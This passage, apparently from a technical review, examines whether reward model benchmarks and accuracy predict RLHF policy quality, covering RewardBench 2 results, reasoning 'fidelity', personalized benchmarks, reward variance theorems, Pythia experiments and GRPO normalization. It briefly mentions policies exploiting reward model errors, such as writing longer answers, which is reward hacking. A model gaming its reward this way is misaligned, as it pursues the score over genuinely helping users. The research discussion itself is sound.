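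One would expect a high correlation here. Best-of-N sampling and DPO use only the order of the scores, so they should depend on accuracy more than PPO does. The benchmark also has the reward model pick one answer out of four, which is a small version of best-of-N sampling. The 113 reward models ranged from very poor to very good, which makes any correlation look stronger. The team also chose a fairly weak language model to write the answers. Stronger ones got so many questions right that the reward model's choice mattered less. A developer choosing between two good reward models for a strong language model should therefore expect less help from the benchmark than 0.87 suggests.

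### PPO results level off

The same team then used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with each of 17 reward models, nearly all of them versions of the same few recipes. They measured the resulting policies on nine tests, on which the model averaged 54.1 before PPO.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Average after PPO | Average with best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with the policy's own lineage and prompts | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
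| Three trained on flipped labels | 6.1; 21.9; 42.0 | 38.0; 54.2; 56.4 | 20.8; 39.7; 49.8 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.6; 66.7 | 58.5; 57.0 | 49.2; 50.0 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4; 71.9; 72.9 | 56.4; 55.8; 54.5 | 54.7; 55.7; 56.4 |

(The two averages cover different tests, so they can be compared only within a column.)

In the first row, benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to nearly the same result. The best policy, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.6 on the benchmark. The highest-scoring of the nine reward models produced a policy at 59.8. Among these nine, the benchmark score correlates at about 0.7 with the best-of-16 results and slightly negatively with the PPO results. The negative sign means little, because the nine policies are within 1.2 points of each other. Ivison and colleagues found the same 1.2-point spread with their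 four reward models.

A very low benchmark score did predict a poor result after training. The reward model that scored 6.1 had learned largely inverted preferences, and PPO with it lowered the policy's score to 38.0. The correlation between benchmark scores and PPO results is about 0.7 across all 17 reward models, but only 0.2 without this one.

There are at least two possible reasons for the plateau. The policy may have learned most of what it can from PPO on these prompts, in which case a better reward model would not help. A comparable policy trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data also reached 60.3, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, the tests may be too coarse to detect the difference. The team reports the best checkpoint from each PPO run, not the last. This is reasonable, since developers do the same, but it hides any later decline due to over-optimization.

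Performance may decline later in training if the policy learns to exploit the reward model, as it did in *Nemotron-Cascade* by writing longer answers. A benchmark with a fixed set of answers can't detect this kind of weakness if none of them resemble what the policy eventually learns to write.

### Reward models from a different lineage

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (bottom row of the table) had the highest benchmark scores of all 17 and gave the best results in best-of-16 sampling. Yet PPO with them improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with about 6 points for the matched reward models. Of the three, the one with the highest benchmark score trained the worst policy. Reward models that matched the policy but had learned from different prompts did somewhat better, though still worse than the fully matched ones.

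The mismatch was small by ordinary standards. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT come from the same pretrained model, use the same tokenizer, and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained. They also tested the 17 reward models on the first RewardBench, PPE and RM-Bench. The three mismatched models scored at or near the top each time, so these benchmarks wouldn't have predicted the gap either.

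It is unclear why lineage matters. The team found that reward models give slightly higher scores to answers written by the language model they were built on. During PPO, a uniform penalty on the policy's style would cancel out, because the policy writes all the answers being compared. But a reward model could still give higher scores to the answers that most resemble its own base model's, and so train the policy to write more like that model. This would explain why best-of-16 sampling is less affected, since it selects once and doesn't change the policy. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

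Other experiments suggest that a mismatch isn't always harmful. In the Arena study, InternLM2-7B-Reward produced one of the best results although it comes from a different model family than the Llama policy, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B gave no improvement despite having the same origins as the policy. That study used DPO on answers sampled once from the untrained policy, so the policy had less opportunity to drift. For PPO, Malik and colleagues recommend that developers use the training data and settings of the top reward model on the leaderboard to build one from their own language model, instead of downloading the top model itself.

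### When better reward models did train better policies

In some studies, the order of the reward models carries over to the policies almost exactly. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers, after flipping some of its labels with a probability that varied by answer. Their method uses a small set of clean labels to estimate how likely each remaining label is to be wrong, then corrects the training loss accordingly. They compared it with four existing methods and with ordinary training, which ignores the errors.

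They judged the six resulting reward models by R², which measures how close the scores come to the correct labels. A perfect match gives 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. Ordinary training reached 0.652, the four existing methods between 0.733 and 0.771, and CleanRM 0.803. They then used GRPO to train two policies, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, with each reward model, and measured safety on three benchmarks. In all six combinations of policy and benchmark, the safety scores were in the same order as the R² values. On HarmBench, which tests whether a model resists harmful requests, the Qwen policy scored 0.665 with the worst reward model and 0.794 with the best.

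This result is hard to attribute to chance, although the six orderings all depend on the same six reward models and so aren't independent. Several features of the experiment help to explain why the link was so much stronger than in the RewardBench 2 study. By default, all the reward models had the same base model and architecture, so they differed mainly in how well they handled the label errors. The initial policies also had a lot of room to improve on safety. Finally, the training data and the final tests concerned the same quality, whereas general benchmarks cover many.

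R² also differs from pairwise accuracy because it depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. The experiment therefore supports the view that better reward models train better policies, but it doesn't show that pairwise accuracy is the right measure of "better". R² can't be the whole explanation either, because two of the methods differed by only 0.002 in R², yet the one with the higher value won all six comparisons. CleanRM also had a larger average error, measured as the distance between scores and labels, than another method but still trained safer policies.

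Pan and colleagues created the label errors artificially, using another reward model's predictions to decide which labels to flip. Real labelers' errors may follow other patterns, and the advantage of correcting them could be smaller.

### Scoring the reasons as well as the verdict

If accuracy can't separate good reward models, researchers can use variants of it that weight errors by the harm they do. Another proposal is to check whether a model's reasons for its choice are good. This applies only to generative reward models, which are language models that write an analysis of two answers before choosing between them.

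In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They used each to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, by PPO. The reward was +1 when the reward model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer written by another language model, and −1 otherwise. Rewards rose steadily in both runs. The policy kept improving on independent tests when trained with Qwen3-14B, but its results collapsed when trained with RRM-32B.

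The two models differed much more in their reasons. A model can choose the better answer because it uses bullet points, when the actual difference is that the other answer is insensitive. The paper calls this "spurious correctness" and measures it as the share of correct verdicts whose reasons don't match a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with written comments, the share was 59% for RRM-32B and 40% for Qwen3-14B. The fidelity score combines both requirements:

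$$\text{fidelity} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{spurious correctness}).$$

For RRM-32B this gives 0.747 × 0.41, or about 31%, and for Qwen3-14B 0.741 × 0.60, or about 44%.

The team also trained new reward models from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, rewarding some for every correct verdict and others only when the reasons were right too. The table lists every reward model the team used for RLHF, with its HelpSteer3 result and the average score on eight tests of the policy trained with it. The policy averaged 53.9 before training.

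| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Fidelity (%) | Policy average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 30.6 | collapsed |

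On HelpSteer3, fidelity had a correlation of 0.947 with the policy results, compared with 0.366 for accuracy. On the other two benchmarks, the figures were 0.924 against 0.382 and 0.963 against 0.220. These correlations are based on only seven reward models, and the gap between fidelity and accuracy comes mostly from one of them, RRM-32B. Without it, the correlation for accuracy on HelpSteer3 rises from 0.37 to 0.81, while that for fidelity falls from 0.95 to 0.90. Six reward models are too few to distinguish 0.81 from 0.90. RRM-32B is still important, because a developer who relied on accuracy would have had no reason to avoid it. But it is a single case, and it prompted the team to develop the fidelity measure.

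Another problem is that Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and decided whether each reward model's reasons matched them. For two of the three benchmarks, it wrote the explanations knowing only which answer was supposed to win, without any human comments. When the team tested it as a reward model, Gemini 3 Pro also had by far the lowest rate of spurious correctness, from 2 to 6%, so the measure may partly reflect how closely a model's reasoning resembles Gemini's. In a check on 53 cases, its decisions agreed well with those of human annotators, which supports the matching but not the explanations themselves.

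*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by starting from reasons that people wrote. It uses a language model to break the human comments in HelpSteer3 into separate points, such as "exceeds the length limit". A reward model lists its own reasons, and another language model matches them one to one with the human points, so that a single vague reason can't count several times. The reward model's score is the average share of human points that it found. Among 19 language models, the best found only about 40% of the human points. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's score for reasons was almost half that of o3. In one example, both correctly preferred the same set of advertisements. o3 had counted the characters and found that the other set broke the limit, while o3-mini praised the winner for its emoji and for having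 "under 100 characters" in its heading.

Both teams found that training a reward model only on verdicts can make its reasons worse. Lai and colleagues found that such training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised spurious correctness from 40% to 47%. Wang and colleagues saw the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rise from 18% to 62%. A correct verdict earns the full reward however the model arrives at it, so training doesn't favor careful checking over shortcuts that usually work.

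There is less evidence that better reasons lead to better policies. Wang and colleagues compared two reward models in RLHF, one trained on verdicts and the other on verdicts and reasons. On the creative writing part of Arena Hard v2, the policy trained with the second reward model scored 69.1, against 62.0 for the first. On the other part, the scores were 21.2 and 19.1, with overlapping margins of error. But the second reward model was also more accurate, scoring 82.0% against 75.7% on JudgeBench, a difficult test of reasoning and knowledge, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better reasons from the effect of higher accuracy.

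A language model may also settle on a verdict first and then write a justification for it, so the written reasons may not be the real ones. Fidelity could still be a useful measure in that case because it is a harder test. In the table above, accuracy varies by about 3 points and fidelity by 23, which makes it easier to tell reward models apart by fidelity. Writing out its reasoning doesn't in itself give a reward model an advantage, since Raychev and colleagues found that their direct judges trained better policies in most settings. Fidelity also can't be measured for ordinary reward models, which output only a number.

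### Benchmarks for individual preferences

In general benchmarks, the same answer counts as better for every user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which the better answer depends on who is asking. Each question comes with a list of points that a particular user wanted addressed. A language model wrote one answer that covers those points and one that avoids them, both meant to be accurate and well written. Human annotators rated how well each answer covered the user's points, giving the chosen answers almost 5 out of 5 and the rejected ones about 1.5.

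The best reward model reached 76% accuracy in its strongest subject area. In the main test, however, the reward models had to predict which answer the user would prefer without the list of points or any information about the user. They probably did better than chance because the answers differed in general quality. The annotators rated the rejected answers somewhat lower for helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 compared with about 4.9 for the chosen ones. Giving the reward models the user's history directly made them less accurate, but having another model first turn the history into a list of likely wishes helped more.

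The team tested whether the benchmark predicts training results by using six reward models with a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. A larger language model judged the policy's answers against each user's list. The benchmark's ranking of the reward models had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with their ranking by best-of-16 results and 0.37 with their ranking after PPO. Two older personalized benchmarks reached at most 0.14. The new benchmark looked better on measures that give extra weight to the top of the ranking.

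These numbers don't support Ma and colleagues' description of their benchmark as a faithful predictor of training results. With six reward models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Swapping two neighbors in a ranking of six can change the correlation by more than 0.2, which is about as large as the benchmark's advantage over the older ones after PPO. Ma and colleagues point out that each reward model's accuracy is precise to within about three percentage points because it is based on roughly a thousand pairs per subject area. But showing whether accuracy on this benchmark predicts how well a policy turns out would require more reward models, since more pairs only make each model's accuracy more certain.

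## Why can a perfectly accurate reward model teach slowly?

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce. Training is then slow, because policy gradient methods take small steps when scores are close to the average. Razin and colleagues proved this for an idealized form of training, and their experiments with small language models mostly support it. There is good reason to think that very low reward variance slows training, but the case for using variance to choose among ordinary reward models is much weaker. GRPO removes part of the problem by rescaling the scores for each prompt.

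### How scores move the policy

For a policy $\pi_\theta$ and a prompt $x$, the reward variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-V(x)\big)^2\Big], \qquad V(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)].$$

Reward variance equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers sampled independently from the policy. Each answer counts in proportion to its probability, so the score of an answer that the policy almost never gives has almost no effect. The same reward model can therefore have high variance for one policy and low variance for another.

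The simplest kind of policy shows why this matters. It stores a separate adjustable number $\theta_y$, called a logit, for every possible answer $y$, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi(y) = e^{\theta_y}/\sum_{y'}e^{\theta_{y'}}$. Razin and colleagues call this a tabular policy. Raising the logit of $y$ makes $y$ more likely and takes probability from all other answers in proportion to what they have:

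$$\frac{\partial \pi(y')}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y')\big(\mathbb{1}[y'=y]-\pi(y)\big).$$

Multiplying by the scores and adding over all answers $y'$ gives the effect on the average score:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big).$$

Each answer's logit moves by its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. (A KL penalty subtracts $\lambda\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ from each score, but this term is zero at the start of training.) Over all answers, the sizes of these moves add up to the average distance between a score and the mean, which can't exceed the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. If the variance is close to zero, no logit moves much, no matter how good or bad the policy's answers are. Razin and colleagues describe this as a flat landscape, where small changes to the policy barely change the objective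 even if a much better policy exists further away.

This derivation doesn't apply directly to real language models, which share their parameters across answers and write one token at a time. But Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, had already proved a similar bound for them. The gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the variance to the power of one third. The proof separates the answers that score within some distance $c$ of the mean from the rest. The answers near the mean contribute at most an amount proportional to $c$, because their scores hardly differ. The rest have a total probability of at most the variance divided by $c^2$, by Chebyshev's inequality. Setting $c$ to the cube root of the variance balances the two contributions. The bound also covers PPO, whose gradient equals the ordinary one at the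 start of each round of updates.

In the 2023 experiments, the policy caused the low variance. In three of the seven datasets of GRUE, a text generation benchmark, the pretrained models GPT-2 and T5 answered many prompts with texts that were all about equally poor. Reinforcement learning did little to improve the answers to those prompts. The later work is about the case where the answers differ in quality but the reward model gives them nearly the same reward.

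### An example with four answers

Suppose a policy has four possible answers to a prompt. Reward model A ranks all six pairs of answers correctly. Reward model B swaps the second-best and third-best answers, so it gets five of the six pairs right.

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Score from A | Score from B | Logit change under A | Logit change under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0014 | 0.135 |
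| 2 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.99 | −0.51 | 0.0016 | −0.070 |
| 3 | 0.45 | −1 | 0.98 | −0.50 | −0.0029 | −0.065 |
| 4 | almost 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

(Logit changes are per unit of time at the start of training.)

Both reward models' scores span −1 to 1, but most of A's range separates the fourth answer, which the policy never gives, from the rest. The policy's average score is 0.9865 under A, with a standard deviation of 0.0065, and −0.3545 under B, with a standard deviation of 0.45. The logit of the best answer therefore rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.9865) = 0.00135 under A and by 0.1 × (1 + 0.3545) = 0.135 under B, a hundred times as much.

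Converting the logit changes into probabilities shows that the true reward initially rises by about 0.0013 per unit of time under A and 0.026 under B, about 20 times as fast. B's mistake does little harm because the second and third answers both lose probability to the first. Under A, about 83% of the probability the third answer loses goes to the second, which is only mediocre.

Without a KL penalty, both reward models would eventually lead the policy to the best answer, but with the penalty, A also leads to a worse final policy. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.05$, the value in Razin and colleagues' experiments, the best answer ends up with a probability of 13% under A and practically 100% under B. A gives the best answer such a small score advantage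 that it doesn't offset the penalty for moving far from the initial policy.

### Theorem 1: low variance limits speed

Theorem 1 turns the flat landscape into a minimum training time. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time until the average reward on some prompt has risen by $\gamma$. For any language model that writes token by token,

$$t_\gamma \;\geq\; \frac{C}{L^2J^2}\cdot \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta(0)}(\cdot|x')}[r(x',y)]\Big]^{-1/3}.$$

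Here $\pi_{\theta(0)}$ is the initial policy, and the average is over the training prompts $x'$. $L$ is the maximum answer length, $J$ measures how strongly the model's parameters affect its logits, and $C$ depends on $\gamma$ and the KL penalty. The bound applies to both the ground truth reward and the score used in training. If the variance is 1,000 times lower, the minimum time is ten times longer.

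A small gradient at the start isn't enough to prove that learning will be slow, since the gradient could grow quickly once the policy begins to change. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the reward variance grows slowly when it is small, at a rate of at most a constant times its 4/3 power. So the gradient stays small for a while, and the parameters hardly move. With so little change in the policy, its average reward can't rise much under any reward function.

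The theorem assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from a few sampled answers. It also assumes infinitely small steps, so "time" means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The factor $J$ could also grow during training and offset a low variance, although Razin and colleagues see no sign of this in their experiments.

The bound is also loose. For tabular policies, Razin and colleagues prove a stronger version in which the exponent is −1/2. In the example above, with the true rewards halved to fit the theorem's range of −1 to 1, this version implies that raising the true reward by 0.5 under A takes at least 36 units of time, whereas at the initial speed it would take nearly 400. For real language models, the minimum is far lower still because of the factor $L^2$, which is about 262,000 for answers of up to 512 tokens. The theorem therefore supports the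 claim that low variance slows training, but it can't be used to predict how long a particular run will take.

### Theorem 2: accuracy doesn't guarantee speed

Theorem 2 shows that for any initial tabular policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the ground truth reward takes arbitrarily long to rise by $\gamma$. Under another reward model, the ground truth reward rises quickly even though the model ranks almost every pair wrongly. That model's accuracy is at most $2/|\mathcal{Y}|$, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible answers, so with 1,000 possible answers it ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly.

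The slow reward model puts all answers in the correct order but squeezes their scores into an interval of width $1/T$. The standard deviation of the scores is then at most $1/T$, so the minimum training time grows in proportion to $T$, which can be arbitrarily large. The fast reward model gives a score of 1 to a single answer that is good enough to achieve the desired gain, and gives all other answers scores near zero in the wrong order. The chosen answer scores far above the average, so it quickly becomes more likely. This model correctly ranks only the pairs that compare the chosen answer with a worse one.

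The policy learns quickly from the inaccurate model because that model is right about which answer to make more likely, which is all that matters here. Accuracy counts all pairs equally, including the huge number of pairs between answers that will soon have almost no probability. The speed also depends on the initial policy. The proof guarantees a time proportional to one divided by the chosen answer's initial probability, so the guarantee is of little use if the policy initially gives that answer once in a million attempts. Fast learning also requires a weak KL penalty.

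The general version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy. For example, a reward model that is 90% accurate can teach more slowly or more quickly than one that is 60% accurate. The theorem doesn't imply that accuracy is harmful, and it doesn't show how often accurate reward models have low variance in practice.

### Theorem 3: the best reward model depends on the policy

In Theorem 3, Razin and colleagues consider two good answers and two reward models, each of which gives 1 to a different good answer and −1 to everything else. Some initial policies give the first good answer fairly often and the second almost never, while others do the reverse. All the policies start with the same average ground truth reward. Each reward model quickly trains the policies that already give its rewarded answer fairly often, and trains the others arbitrarily slowly.

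A math question might have both an algebraic and a geometric solution, and a reward model might accept only the algebraic one. A policy that sometimes uses algebra can learn from this reward model, but one that always uses geometry gets −1 every time, so its reward variance is zero and it learns nothing. A ranking of reward models that ignores the policy therefore can't be right for both policies. This kind of mismatch may be one reason the reward models from a different lineage did poorly in the RewardBench 2 study.

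### The Pythia experiments

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, after fine-tuning it on 10,000 example answers. They used ArmoRM as the ground truth and trained five reward models on its labels for about 33,000 prompts, varying the share of prompts whose answers came from Pythia rather than UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores divided by 1,000 on half of the policy's training prompts. The division doesn't change how the answers to each prompt rank, so this model is perfectly accurate.

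To put the reward models on a common scale, the team collected ten answers from the initial policy for each of 500 prompts and adjusted each model's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all 5,000 answers.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy (%) | Off-policy accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy prompts | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
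| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| ArmoRM, squeezed on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

After this adjustment, the reward variance is roughly the share of a reward model's total spread in scores that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. For ArmoRM, this share is only about a quarter. The rest comes from differences between prompts, because some prompts get higher scores whatever the answer. The policy can't learn from those differences, because the baseline for each prompt cancels them.

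The team then trained the policy with each reward model for six epochs using RLOO, with two sampled answers per prompt, and repeated each run three times. The gain in ground truth reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance, −0.507 with off-policy accuracy and −0.283 with on-policy accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.940. This makes sense because variance helps the policy raise its score, and accuracy makes it more likely that a higher score means a better answer.

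In the first couple of epochs, training with one of the less accurate reward models even raised the ground truth reward faster than training with ArmoRM, the ground truth reward model. But with the trained reward models, the ground truth reward leveled off sooner and in some cases fell, because the policy had begun to exploit their errors. This happened especially with reward models that were accurate off-policy but inaccurate on-policy. Accurate reward models also changed the policy less, as measured by KL divergence, for the same gain in ground truth reward. The advantage of high variance is therefore speed, which matters most when training is short.

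The correlations come from only six reward models, the five trained ones and the squeezed one. With so few, the true correlation behind 0.834 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.98. Among the five trained models, variance and on-policy accuracy have a correlation of 0.999, so their effects can't be separated. On-policy accuracy looks like a poor predictor only because of the squeezed model, which is artificial. Dividing half of its scores by 1,000 has nearly the same effect as giving the policy no feedback on half of its prompts. Razin and colleagues report that other percentages and divisors led to similar trends.

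After the first epoch, the squeezed model had still produced a larger gain than the reward model trained entirely off-policy, which had nearly three times its variance but ranked only 59% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. This follows from the published rank correlations, which fit only one order of the six gains, from largest to smallest: the reward models with 50%, 75%, 100% and 25% on-policy prompts, the squeezed model, and the entirely off-policy model.

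Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment four times with Pythia-1B, a smaller model. The table shows correlations with the gain in ground truth reward after one epoch.

| Experiment | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | −0.507 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | −0.070 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, scores rescaled differently | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.033 | 0.808 |
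| Pythia-1B, another ground truth model | 0.391 | 0.264 | −0.176 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.259 | 0.050 | −0.507 | 0.286 |

The link between variance and ground truth reward was much weaker in all four repeats, though variance was always a better predictor than off-policy accuracy. The combined measure still predicted reward well in three of them. In the last row, fine-tuning on UltraFeedback had made the policy's answers more like the off-policy ones, so the five trained reward models had similar variances, between 0.685 and 0.755. Differences that small could explain little of the variation in ground truth reward.

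Variance predicted the gain in the proxy reward much better, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.98. This is partly arithmetic, because when a policy moves from its average answers to answers one standard deviation better, its score rises more if the standard deviation is larger.

### Four public reward models

In a second set of experiments, Razin and colleagues chose four reward models published by other teams, with a wide range of RewardBench scores. They used each to train six initial policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families with RLOO for two epochs. "SFT" marks policies they had fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, and "Instruct" marks policies that Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

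| | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench score | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Off-policy accuracy (%) | 83.8 | 80.2 | 86.0 | 80.0 |
| Gain, Pythia-1B SFT | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Gain, Pythia-2.8B SFT | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Gain, Llama-3.2-1B SFT | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Gain, Llama-3.2-3B SFT | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
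| Gain, Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Gain, Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

(Gains are in ground truth reward, averaged over three runs.)

As Theorem 3 suggests, no reward model was best for every policy. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly best for Llama-3.2-1B SFT, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B for the 1B Instruct model. But the best choice depended only modestly on the policy. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which had the highest RewardBench score, gave the best average result for four of the six policies, and the differences for the 3B Instruct policy were within the margin of error.

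Choosing the reward model with the highest reward variance would never have found the one that gave the largest gain in ground truth reward. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all six policies, and it always produced the largest gain in its own score. But it also had the lowest on-policy accuracy, between 64% and 68%, and it gave the smallest gain in ground truth reward for four policies. Choosing by off-policy accuracy would have found the best reward model for one policy, and choosing by on-policy accuracy would have found it for three, or four counting a tie for the highest accuracy.

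This doesn't contradict the theorems. For any one policy, the highest variance was at most 39% above the lowest, which changes the minimum time in Theorem 1 by only about 12%. When all the candidates have enough variance, accuracy on the policy's own answers can easily matter more than differences in variance. The findings support avoiding low variance more than they support always increasing it.

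All the policies in these experiments had about 3 billion parameters or fewer, and the ground truth was always another reward model. Nobody has shown how often a reward model's variance is low enough to slow the training of a much larger policy.

### Can a developer just rescale the scores?

Multiplying the scores increases their variance, but it can't correct uneven spacing between them, like that of reward model A in the example above. Multiplying A's scores by 69 would give them the same standard deviation as B's, but it would also give the fourth answer a score of −69. If the policy produced that answer, a single sample could cause a very large update.

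Rescaling also multiplies noise. Training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers, so if the true gradient is tiny, the estimate may be mostly noise. Razin and colleagues report that rescaling didn't change the trends in preliminary experiments.

One of the Pythia-1B repeats suggests that rescaling can still help. In the row labeled "scores rescaled differently", the team divided each reward model's scores by the square root of its average variance within prompts. This gives all the reward models the same average variance, so the quantity in Theorem 1 can't explain the remaining differences. The published rank correlations imply that the squeezed model moved up from fifth to third of six, and on-policy accuracy became a better predictor than the original variance. Six reward models are too few for firm conclusions, but some of the harm from low variance seems to come from the scale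 of the scores. Larger scores also weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward, which may explain part of the change.

A higher learning rate has a similar limitation. Developers usually train with Adam, an optimizer that already adjusts the step size to the typical size of recent gradients, but it does this for a whole batch of prompts. Razin, Zhou and colleagues note that a prompt with low variance still contributes almost nothing compared with the others in its batch, because a higher learning rate increases every prompt's contribution by the same factor. In their experiments, neither a higher learning rate nor more random sampling solved the problem. The 2025 experiments showed similar trends at different learning rates, until training became unstable.

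Natural policy gradient, a method that corrects for the shape of the landscape, would solve the problem in theory. But it requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which is impractical for a model with billions of parameters. When the policy's answers are all equally poor, a more practical remedy is to do some supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. On some of the GRUE datasets, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward that it reached after fine-tuning on all of them. Fine-tuning works by making the answers vary more in quality, so it wouldn't help with a reward model that can't tell good answers from bad ones.

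### Does GRPO solve the problem?

GRPO is a stronger objection because it rescales the scores for each prompt separately. For a group of $n$ sampled answers, it replaces each score $r_i$ with an advantage:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}.$$

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards removes the effect of a squeeze. In the four-answer example, dividing each reward model's exact gradient by its standard deviation makes the true reward rise by about 0.20 per unit of time under A, the perfectly accurate reward model, and 0.059 under B, so A is now more than three times as fast. Theorem 1 doesn't cover this case, because it assumes training follows the gradient of the ordinary objective.

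Razin and colleagues ran GRPO with only the four public reward models and three of the policies. The best reward model still varied somewhat. For Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma-2-2B gave a gain of 0.131 and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B only 0.067, although both had an on-policy accuracy of 70%. For Llama-3.2-1B SFT, all four were within the margin of error, and the advantage that RM-Tulu-V2-8B had shown with RLOO disappeared. The team didn't run GRPO with the squeezed reward model, so these results don't show whether GRPO would make it teach faster. The listed settings include two sampled answers per prompt. If the GRPO runs used that setting, the size of the gaps between scores had almost no influence on them, because dividing by the standard deviation in a group of two leaves only the order of the scores.

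The main drawback of the division is that it enlarges noise along with small real differences. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as the answer's true value plus random error. If the true values differ by about 0.01 and the errors are about 0.1, 99% of the variance is noise, and GRPO enlarges that noise to the same size as a clear signal on another prompt. In that study, removing the division improved results when the scores were finely graded and noisy, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and free of noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of training language models as agents, derives a lower bound on the error in GRPO's gradient estimate, and this bound doubles whenever the reward variance halves.

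*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) reports an extreme case from training language models to recommend items. The reward for an item could be the share of up to 40 people who had named it. If only one answer in a group contained an item that anyone had named, GRPO gave that answer the same advantage whether one person or all 40 had named the item, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. One training run diverged after about 850 steps. The paper treats this as a worst case, and the division improved results with another model once the team had also controlled answer length.

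Leaving out the division can also do harm. *GDPO* (2026) trained small models to call software tools, with separate rewards for correct calls and correct format. With standard GRPO, 76% of the answers had the correct format. Without the division, the average over five runs was 0%, and overall accuracy was about one percentage point lower.

The division also changes the training objective. For rewards of 0 or 1, earlier work cited in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) showed that GRPO in effect maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$, the share of correct answers. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is about 10 when 1% of the answers are correct and 2 when half are, so GRPO gives extra weight to very hard and very easy prompts. If all the answers in a group get the same score, there are no differences to enlarge, and the group provides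 no useful signal, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) notes.

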